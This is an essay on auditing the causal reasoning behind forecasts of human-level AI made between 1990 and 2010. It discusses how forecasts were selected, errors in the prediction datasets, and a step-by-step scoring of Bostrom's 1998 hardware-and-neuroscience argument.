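# Auditing the causal models behind AI forecasts made between 1990 and 2010

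## The forecasts of 1990–2010 and the causes they named

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can. Between 1990 and 2010, a small number of researchers and futurists published forecasts of when such a machine would arrive, or how it might. People mostly remember the dates, such as 2029 from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 2030 from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Each forecaster also had an explanation of what would produce the machine. Some expected it to come from cheap computers, and others from scientists copying the brain, programmers typing in common sense by hand, or a program rewriting its own code.

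### A date and the cause behind it

A forecaster's causal model is an account of what would bring about or prevent human-level AI, in which changing the causes would change the forecast. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compare such models to those of physics, where certain facts lead to a certain end state and different facts would lead to a different one. Trend extrapolation continues a past pattern without identifying what causes it. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, which worked very well for decades but includes no account of why chips improve.

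Suppose two people make forecasts in 1999. Ana says that a machine will converse as well as a person by 2029, because by then scientists will have scanned a brain and copied its workings into software. Ben says it will happen by 2015, because computers will be cheap enough by then for a program to learn language from huge amounts of text. In 2029, a program that learned from text converses as well as a person. Ana got the year right but the cause wrong, while Ben named the right cause but was fourteen years early. Someone relying on Ana's forecast would have watched the brain-scanning laboratories, seen slow progress, and pushed the date back just as the machine was about to arrive. With Ben's forecast, they would have watched the price of computing instead and could have corrected the date along the way.

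In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that machines or enhanced humans of greater than human intelligence would appear between 2005 and 2030. He drew the dates largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, but the forecast was more than extrapolation because he also described what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most people thought, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, which a reader in 2005 could have checked.

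### Optimism and caution before 1990

AI became a research field around a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and some of its founders thought a couple of decades might be enough to create artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places the peak of the excitement between 1956 and 1973. Two AI pioneers made predictions in that period. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

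This optimism also rested on causal beliefs. Many early researchers thought that chess contained the core of human intellect, so that solving chess would solve most of the rest. Some also thought it would take only a few years to find out how people think. The belief about chess was wrong. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it did not have general intelligence, and general intelligence did not follow from it.

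The mathematician I. J. Good had a more explicit model. Good wrote in 1962 that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With more money, the builders could go from a lizard to a human baby, then educate the baby, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a better machine. This would start an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in ability as machines design their successors. Good first guessed that this would happen in 1978, but by 1970 had changed the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Good kept the idea of an explosion, and several forecasters of the 1990s adopted it.

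Later retellings made the AI forecasts of the 1960s and early 1970s sound more extreme than they were. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

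The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical committee report in 1966. In 1973, the Lighthill report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. By the mid-1970s, most researchers had learned to be careful about predicting dates.

Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to a narrow task. One of them, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks, though on mixed evidence, that this second wave of excitement was about useful commercial products and hardly at all about human-level AI. Even so, older researchers at a 1984 panel coined the phrase "AI winter" to warn of what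 would follow if expectations ran too high.

Published forecasts of human-level AI became very rare. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men made their forecasts by estimating the computing power of the human brain and extending the trend in computers' power until it reached that level. Expert systems played little part in these forecasts.

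Alongside this calculation, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that early AI researchers had failed for lack of hardware and that the shortage was ending. Budgets had shrunk as fast as computers improved, so the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Moravec estimated that this was barely the power of an insect.

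Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank had offered another explanation in 1984. They argued that expert systems relied on twenty-year-old programming techniques and that real advances would require new ideas. If they were right, faster machines alone would not be enough. Much of the disagreement among later forecasters goes back to whether faster machines would be enough.

### The forecasters and their causes

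Much of what followed originated in two books from the 1980s. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised molecular nanotechnology, which is manufacturing with programmed machines that place individual molecules. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) compared brains and computers on a single scale. Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations per second and that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, it would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Ten years later, Moravec had raised the requirement tenfold but still expected home computers to meet it before 2030, because computers were by then improving faster.

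The later forecasters borrowed freely from Moravec and Drexler. Vinge cited Moravec for the hardware trend and argued with Drexler about whether anyone could confine a superhuman machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the lower of his two estimates of the brain's computing power from Moravec. Several of these writers also knew each other through mailing lists and small magazines, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

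The forecasts named computer power more often than any other cause. Moravec gave two dates that are easy to confuse: before 2030 for cheap hardware equal to a brain, and within about half a century, or around 2048, for machines that match people at everything. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom made a case for machines much smarter than the best human brains by about 2033. The case depended on neuroscience as well as hardware, because researchers would get the software by learning how the brain learns. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that making the case did not mean believing it, and put the probability at under 50%.

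Kurzweil's argument also combined hardware and software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives two dates from his 2005 book: 2029 for a machine that can pass a Turing test (a judge conversing with it by text cannot tell it from a person), and about 2045 for the "singularity", a far larger break in human history. The group traces the second date largely to a projection of hardware. Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of his 1999 book, reported that scanners would be able to capture an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025. Around 2009, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, arrived at an average date of 2028, with computer power and better learning algorithms as the main reasons.

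Others considered copying the brain itself. In whole brain emulation, also called uploading, a computer runs a detailed simulation of a particular scanned brain. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), gives no date for this. Hanson asks what would follow if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design intelligence, and his main answer is a population explosion of copied workers and falling wages. Armstrong and colleagues therefore class the essay as a scenario. They class a 2008 report on emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom as a plan, a claim that a certain method would work if someone carried it out.

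Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that engineers should build machines on the principles of the neocortex without copying any particular brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which set out in 2005 to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in fine detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 100,000 times the speed of the fastest computer at the time. In 2009 Markram told an audience in Oxford that building a human brain was possible within ten years.

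Some forecasters expected people to write the intelligence themselves, or at least its first version. From 1984, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project employed people to enter everyday knowledge by hand, with the aim that the program would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Ben Goertzel believed that combining known techniques in one design could produce human-level AI in ten years with a serious effort.

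Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI, a program designed to understand and rewrite itself until it passes human ability. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005. He meant this as a deadline for succeeding before more destructive technologies arrived, and said it was not the most likely date. A year later, in the mailing-list message *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) said his timetable had changed mainly because he now thought he knew how to build the program himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier.

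The table lists the two origins first and then the forecasts in order of date.

| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Date | Main cause | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler 1986 (origin) | Molecular machines, and with them far more powerful computers and AI | No firm date | Molecular nanotechnology | No date to check |
| Moravec 1988 (origin) | Humanlike computing power for $1,000 | 2030 | Computer power | Open |
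| Lenat, around 1990 | A program with enough common sense to learn by reading | Mid-1990s | Hand-coded knowledge | Passed |
| Vinge 1993 | Greater than human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Computer power | Open |
| Hanson 1994 | Copied human brains before designed AI | None | Brain scanning and simulation | No date to check |
| Moravec 1998 | Brain-equal home computers; later, all human skills | Before 2030; about 2048 | Computer power | Both open |
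| Bostrom 1998 | A case for superintelligence | By about 2033 | Computer power and neuroscience | Open |
| Kurzweil 1999 | A machine that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Computer power and a reverse-engineered brain | Open |
| Yudkowsky 2000 | Smarter-than-human AI | Target 2010, ideally 2005 | Self-improving seed AI | Passed |
| Hawkins 2004 | Machines that work on the principles of the neocortex | No date for human level | Brain theory | No date to check |
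| Kurzweil 2005 | Turing test; singularity | 2029; about 2045 | Computer power and a reverse-engineered brain | Both open |
| Goertzel 2006 | Human-level AI and beyond | About 2016, given a serious effort | A designed mind | Passed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom 2008 | Emulation of a whole human brain | Before mid-century, if fairly simple neuron models are enough | Scanning, simulation and computer power | Open |
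| Markram 2009 | A simulated human brain | About 2019 | Detailed brain simulation | Passed |
| Legg, around 2009 | Human-level AI | Average 2028 | Computer power and learning algorithms | Open |

### Which dates have passed

Four of the dates, those of Lenat, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Markram, have passed without the event, though Yudkowsky's was a target and Goertzel's was conditional on effort. The best-known dates, Vinge's and Kurzweil's, are still ahead. Vinge's window runs to the end of 2030, and in *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) stood by it when friends asked whether the world was on schedule. Kurzweil has also held to 2029, which he called "the consistent date I've predicted" in an interview reported in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017).

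Parts of a forecast can come due while the forecast as a whole is still open. Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputer to reach Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, 100 trillion operations per second, between 2004 and 2008. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005. In the same paper, Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012.

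All four people whose dates have passed were forecasting the success of their own project or design. Those who extended a hardware curve chose dates that are still in the future. The curve may have been the better guide, but the comparison is uneven because the hardware forecasters mostly chose dates twenty or more years away, so their forecasts could not be proved wrong as soon as those of Goertzel and Markram, who gave themselves ten years.

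## Choosing which forecasts to audit and recovering what they said

The choice of forecasts partly determines whether people who extended hardware curves did better than people who forecast their own projects. Before scoring, an auditor has to choose a sample by rules that do not favour one outcome, and then find out what each author wrote.

### The largest collection and the error in it

The Singularity Institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. The institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter found 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, including philosophical arguments such as the claim that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

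Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI*. Few forecasters had stated a year and a probability, so Armstrong reduced each statement to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey. If someone predicted only superintelligence, or AI slightly below human level, he used that date unchanged. This made the forecasts comparable but could misrepresent them. The midpoint rule would turn Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, and his forecast would look like a failure today although the window is still open.

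The predicted dates varied widely. After excluding predictions beyond 2100, Armstrong and colleagues found a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Over a third of all the forecasts placed AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Experts and non-experts were similar in this respect, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts predicting AI in 16 to 25 years. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to forecasts of when AI would arrive.

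They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the author's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the author's expected death, so the data gave this idea little support.

The conclusion about experts came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. That entry appeared for 62 predictions and not for the other 33, which matched the reported numbers of experts and non-experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a layperson who deferred to researchers could count as an expert. Some people, including Kurzweil,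 Moravec and Good, were in both groups because the collection held several of their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field, separating researchers who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
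| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different after the correction, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The comparison of 26 years with 27 is not evidence about expertise. The wide scatter and the cluster around twenty years remain, since neither depends on who counts as an expert. The new table does not show that any group was right.

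Grace's group had meanwhile cleaned the collection by removing duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions that one person made less than ten years apart, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The group also added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. The median date stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's rules, but moved to 2037 when the group instead recorded the year from which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. The group tried this second method partly because the midpoint rule can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably mean much the same.

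### How many independent forecasts there are

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions into four groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser lists 29 in the remaining group, "other", which would bring the total to 75. The correct number is probably 19, since the total is then 65 and the first three groups make up 71% of it, consistent with his figure of about 70%.

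The early scientists wrote before 1971 and Kruel's interviews took place after 2010, so on this count at most 37 of the 65 predictions can date from 1990 to 2010. The futurists made 18 predictions, about half that number. Members of the circle discussed the singularity, and the use of technology to extend human abilities, on the mailing lists Extropy Chat and SL4. Those who stayed off the lists regularly spoke or corresponded with people on them.

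The people who assembled the collection had ties to the same circle. Yudkowsky, a frequent contributor to Extropy Chat, co-founded MIRI, which commissioned the search. MIRI also created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from another network, such as the machine learning community, might have found a fairly different set.

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when the forecasters are linked to one another. Suppose n forecasts have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Eighteen forecasts therefore count as 18 if r is zero, about four if r is 0.2, and about two if r is 0.5. Nobody has measured r for the futurists, so these values are only illustrations.

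Forecasts that share an input can have correlated errors. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was wrong, for example, Bostrom's forecast contains the same error because it used that estimate. An auditor should check the estimate once and note everyone who relied on it, since counting it separately for each forecaster would count one success or failure several times.

A larger collection would not solve this by itself. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of machine learning researchers, reports that AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, of varying quality. Adding one prediction from a neuroscientist unfamiliar with the mailing lists would be more useful than adding another fifty from the same lists.

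### Sceptics and people who gave no date

Predictions that human-level AI will come early are more likely to be published than predictions that it will come late. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Authors and publishers like surprising claims, and someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect AI by then will mention it, while the others may leave it out. By comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, AI Impacts estimated that these effects shift the median published date earlier by less than a decade.

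Optimists are also more likely to choose AI as a career. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. Part of that gap could reflect real knowledge, so AI Impacts treats the full gap as roughly an upper limit on the bias between the two groups.

The oldest entries show how far published statements can differ from general opinion. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI within thirty years, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the results of a larger survey from 1972 were less optimistic. The original collection seems to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

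We have no such check for the 1990s, because Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. Present-day surveys are much better. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and tested for bias in who chose to respond, but nobody can now do the same for 1995.

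An auditor can at least deliberately include sceptics, whom the usual collection methods tend to miss. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An earlier version of the MIRI collection recorded this as a prediction by Kurzweil and left out Kapor's side. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, found no prediction from before the 1990s with a date more than fifty years ahead. Many early doubters had said that AI could never happen, which gave no year to plot, so a graph of dates leaves them out and makes the early decades look more optimistic than they were.

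The sample should also include forecasts that name a cause but no date. These are some of the 162 predictions that a study of timelines has to discard. Leaving them out would exclude Drexler's case for molecular nanotechnology and Hanson's essay on copied brains. Because a forecast with no deadline can never be late, it needs to include something else that could turn out wrong, such as a device that has to work or an order of events. Hanson's scenario includes an order of events, with copied brains coming before designed intelligence.

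These rules produce a hand-picked sample, so the share of correct forecasts in it does not estimate how often AI forecasters in general are right. It is also tempting to pick people whose forecasts are already known to have succeeded or failed. The best protection is to set the rules before choosing any forecasts. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong asked anyone who wanted to recode the predictions to choose their criteria in advance, and supplied a copy of the data without his own estimates.

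### The earliest full statement

For each person in the sample, the audit should use one text, the earliest that gives both the prediction and the reasons for it. An early text is best because its author had seen the least of what followed. The text must include the reasons because a date mentioned in an interview usually comes without them. Using one text per person also avoids counting a forecaster who gives many talks more than once.

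When an author publishes a new calculation, as Moravec did in 1998, an auditor should treat it as a second forecast with its own date and leave the first unchanged. The auditor should also keep dates for different events separate, such as the two Moravec gave.

Later reinterpretations should not change a forecast's score. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people edit their memories without noticing and recall having been right when they were wrong, so only the words written at the time count. Bostrom's 2008 postscript is good evidence of what he thought in 2008, but his 1998 argument must be judged as he published it. Yudkowsky's 2000 plan also stays in the sample, although he has disowned it. Armstrong applied this rule to himself by including in the collection his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer stands by.

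This rule has a drawback, because an author's later explanation can clear up a real ambiguity. A sensible compromise is to use the explanation to find a relevant passage in the original, but never to add a condition or date that the original lacks.

Auditing a forecast requires its original text, but much of the MIRI collection came from secondary sources. When Muehlhauser looked up the originals, he often found that they differed from the secondary sources.

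### The quotation attributed to Minsky

In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had promised a machine within "three to eight years" that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and that would be a genius a few months later. Minsky denied having made this promise. Darrach also reported that other researchers thought the timeline a little wishful and estimated fifteen years instead.

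Minsky's denial has a good deal of support. Muehlhauser cites the historian Pamela McCorduck, who reported that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal. He also cites an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place, because the laboratory was changing computers throughout the visit. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot, suitably equipped, could explore the moon for months, but according to another historian, Daniel Crevier, it could barely manage a straight corridor.

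Minsky may still have said it. Muehlhauser did not find the rebuttal and asked whether anyone still had a copy. Minsky later said that his view at the time had been closer to that of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who put the wait at between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. An auditor cannot tell from this evidence what Minsky expected in 1970, so it is better to use his 1967 forecast of "within a generation", which is in his own published writing.

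People still repeat the disputed quotation, and some have added to it. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online archive of failed forecasts, gives 1978 as the predicted date without mentioning the denial. It also states that the prediction relied on rapid extensions of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but the quotation in *Life* mentions no method. Anyone who used this entry to audit Minsky's causal model would be scoring a cause that the archive added.

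American Heritage (2001) quoted Minsky as saying that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", but in Darrach's article he says that they might if we are lucky, and sets no deadline. The magazine also gave 1985 as the year by which Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do. Simon's 1960 text said twenty years, which gives 1980. The magazine may have counted from a 1965 reprint. Going back to the earliest statement prevents this kind of error.

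The MIRI collection also included Darrach's article. Grace noticed that his entry was marked "expert authority", so the 2012 study had counted Darrach, a magazine journalist, among its 62 experts.

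## Breaking a forecast into causal steps and scoring each step

An auditor who has the original text still has to turn it into claims that someone can check one at a time. The procedure is:

1. State what the author predicted, and by when.
2. List the steps that lead to the prediction, with one checkable claim in each.
3. Add any assumption that the argument needs and the author left out.
4. Mark the load-bearing steps, meaning those whose failure would leave the author without a reason for the conclusion.
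5. For each cause, note whether the author calls it necessary for the result or enough to produce it.
6. Score the steps, then judge the model as a whole.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is a good worked example because it is short, shows its arithmetic, and combines a hardware trend with an account of where the software would come from. A journal published it in 1998, but a version dated 10 December 1997 already gave the same predicted dates and calculations (Bostrom, 1997). The passages on software are longer and more cautious in the journal version.

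### What the paper predicts

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in almost every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This is a higher bar than human-level AI, which he treats as an earlier stage. If machines have matched but not surpassed people by about 2033, his deadline, the prediction will have failed even though most of its steps came true.

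Other forecasts are less clear about what they predict, so an auditor has to interpret them first. Armstrong and colleagues mention a prediction of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, which leaves the reader to work out what would count as one. They advise looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, and warn against broadening an opponent's claim or narrowing the claim of a forecaster one favours.

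They also sort predictions into four types: timelines, which date a milestone; scenarios, like Hanson's essay on copied brains; plans, like the 2008 report on emulation; and "issues and metastatements", which cover problems facing some or all approaches to AI, including arguments that it is impossible. Bostrom's paper contains three of the four: a timeline for hardware, a plan for getting the software by imitating the brain, and a scenario in which human-level AI soon leads to superintelligence. The type matters for scoring because a plan hasn't failed if nobody tried it, and a scenario can't be scored until its condition comes about.

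A separate list of prediction methods includes causal models, trends without a stated cause, philosophical argument, expert and non-expert judgement, and the "outside view", in which the forecaster groups similar past cases and expects the next one to resemble them. Many forecasts combine several of these methods, and judgement is the easiest to overlook. For example, a forecaster may use Moore's law to predict, to the nearest year, when computers will reach a certain speed, but the claim that a computer of that speed will be intelligent is still the forecaster's opinion.

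### The hardware calculation

Bostrom used two estimates of the brain's computing power. For the high one, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He took the low estimate, 10¹⁴, from Moravec, who had compared the human retina with programs that detect edges in images and scaled the result up to the whole brain.

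The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speed doubles every d years, the date at which it reaches a requirement R is

date = 1997.95 + d × log₂(R / 1.5 × 10¹²).

Reaching 10¹⁴ would take about six doublings, which means 2004 at one doubling a year and 2007 at one every eighteen months. Bostrom wrote 2004 to 2008. For the high estimate he gave 2015 and 2024, which match the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. The rounded 10¹⁷ would have given 2014 and 2022.

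When computing power grows exponentially, large disagreements about the brain lead to only small disagreements about dates. Bostrom's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, which is about ten doublings of computing power, or ten to fifteen years. Two forecasters can therefore agree closely on a date while holding very different views of what a brain does, and their agreement is weak evidence that either view is correct.

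Bostrom also wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012. The dates for the high estimate fall after that, so they depend on the trend continuing through a period for which he doubted it. An auditor should score them separately from the dates for the low estimate.

### Necessary, enough, and left unsaid

Bostrom treated fast hardware as necessary but not sufficient, since superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware". A necessary cause sets the earliest possible date. If human-level AI needs both hardware that matches the brain and knowledge of how the brain learns, it cannot arrive before the later of the two. A sufficient set of causes sets the latest date, because the result should follow soon after the last of them is in place.

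Bostrom never shows how the date of 2033 follows from the rest of his argument, but the steps can be reconstructed. His latest hardware date is 2024. He thought AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines as fast as the best supercomputers, which gives 2034. By then, neuroscience would have had more than twenty years beyond his guess of 2012. On this reading, 2033 is roughly the latest date the hardware argument allows, and it holds only if hardware and brain science together are enough.

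Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which yields to effort, from work that needs insight. With grind, people can be confident that enough labour and money will produce the result, and managers who are not directly involved often estimate the length of such projects quite well. Moore's law is the extreme case, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady curve. Insight is much harder to schedule. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still open when they wrote in 2014. Nobody could have predicted the date of a proof from the number of mathematicians working on it.

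Bostrom's hardware steps mostly require steady, incremental work. His software step requires insight, because it depends on neuroscientists discovering the brain's learning rules and initial structure. Most of the forecast's uncertainty therefore comes from his guess of 2012 for the software step, although most of his arithmetic concerns hardware, which was easier to predict.

The paper also assumes, without saying so, that a machine could learn with roughly as much computation as a brain performs during childhood. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at Bostrom's two estimated speeds, a childhood takes between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the machine needed many more operations to learn, its hardware would have to be much faster than those estimates. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, five times the low figure, and GPT-3 was well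 short of human level. This does not refute the assumption, because some other method might learn as efficiently as a child.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on some of the claims in the paper. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007 and listed possible replacements, such as gallium arsenide. The argument requires only that computers kept getting faster, whether or not he was right about the limit.

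### Testing a trend by changing history

An auditor can check a causal model by checking its causes, but Moore's law doesn't specify any. For such models, Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual test of whether the model would still have held if history had gone somewhat differently. *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, a longer account they cite, describes two ways a model can fail. A plausible change to the past could alter the trend, and therefore the prediction, while the real outcome stays the same, or it could alter the outcome but leave the trend unchanged. In either case, the trend is a poor guide to the outcome.

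They applied the test to the model of economic history in Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), which fits estimates of world production over two million years with three periods of steady exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Production grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth in each period was about a hundred times faster than in the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that another period might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days. Only workers that people could copy, such as AIs or emulated brains, could plausibly produce such growth, so the model is indirectly a forecast of AI.

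The result is very sensitive to details because there are so few transitions to learn from. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, the mailing-list message announcing the work, Hanson (1998) expected the change within about fifty years and a doubling time between one month and four years. In another account, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he noted that the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years, sixty times faster than under farming. But the fitted curve implied that industry was still speeding up towards a doubling time of six years, 150 times faster than under farming. Anyone extending the pattern has to choose between those ratios.

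Different histories could have changed the inputs. A worse climate could have kept people hunting for much longer, or more species suited to domestication could have made farming start earlier. Industry might have started in ancient Greece, or much later if Europe had lacked coal. Each change would move the predicted date of the next transition without making AI any easier or harder to build. The outcome could also have changed with the same record of economic growth. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice, and emulation might have been possible in the 1960s or 1970s.

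Moore's law holds up much better under this test. If Intel had gone bankrupt early, or engineers had missed a particular way of making chips, the trend would probably have continued by other means. The test did show that the trend may depend on a market economy, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

Readers of the longer account raised good objections. One pointed out that Greece had steam engines and mathematicians but no industrial revolution, so it must have lacked something else, such as a use for cheap coal. The same reader calculated that starting industry two thousand years earlier would shorten the gap between farming and industry only from about 12,000 years to 10,000, and might move Hanson's forecast by a decade. Another noted that people in at least seven places invented farming independently within a few thousand years, so its date may have been less accidental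 than the test assumes. Another objection was that Moore's law was based on about 25 doublings and Hanson's model on about four cases, which might explain the whole difference. The test was also gentler with Moore's law, since it didn't include an asteroid strike on the world of 1985.

The result therefore depends on what the tester finds plausible, so two people with different views of history can reach different verdicts. The test is most useful for exposing assumptions, such as the need for a market economy. It cannot show that a trend will continue or that faster chips lead to AI. A trend that could survive Intel's bankruptcy may still end when transistors approach the size of atoms. For Bostrom's paper, the test supports the hardware dates up to about 2012 but not the neuroscience date, which a delay in one recording technique could have moved by years.

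### A scale for scoring steps

Four scores are enough for most forecasts.

| Score | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Held | Events matched the claim, close to any date the author gave |
| Reached by another route | The argument got what it needed from this step, but by different means |
| Failed | The claim was wrong, and nothing else did its job in the argument |
| Not yet testable | The date is still ahead, or the necessary conditions have not come about |

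The category "reached by another route" covers a step that failed while something else did the same job. In that case, the forecast's conclusion may still hold even though the author's advice about where to look does not. A true-or-false mark would lose this distinction, which is the most useful information. If a step came true late, the auditor should note how late. If only part of a step was right, the auditor should split it in two and score each part, because a half mark doesn't show which part was right.

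Here is the scale applied to Bostrom's paper.

| Step | Load-bearing? | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow computers had held AI back | No; it answers an objection | Held | Older neural-network methods worked far better on faster machines |
| The best computers reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2004–2008 | Yes | Held | Blue Gene/L had passed it by October 2005 |
| They reach the high estimate in 2015–2024 | Only if the low estimate is too low | Held | Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 and Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020 |
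| AI laboratories get such machines within ten more years | Yes | Held | By 2017 a single AI chip could do about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations per second |
| That speed is enough to run human-level AI | Yes | Not yet testable | No machine yet does the full range of human intellectual work |
| Learning needs no more computing than a childhood (unstated) | Yes | Not yet testable | Current methods may be less efficient than others |
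| Backpropagation does not scale to large networks | No | Failed | Engineers have used it to train very large networks |
| Neuroscience supplies the learning rules and starting structure by about 2012 | Yes | Reached by another route | Engineers scaled up a method they already had |
| A general learner can acquire many skills without a special design for each | Yes | Reached by another route | One kind of artificial network learned language, images and code |
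| Cameras, microphones and robot limbs supply the experience | Yes | Reached by another route | Models learned mainly from stored text and images |
| Profit and competition overcome resistance to AI | Yes | Held so far | Investment grew and no general ban followed |
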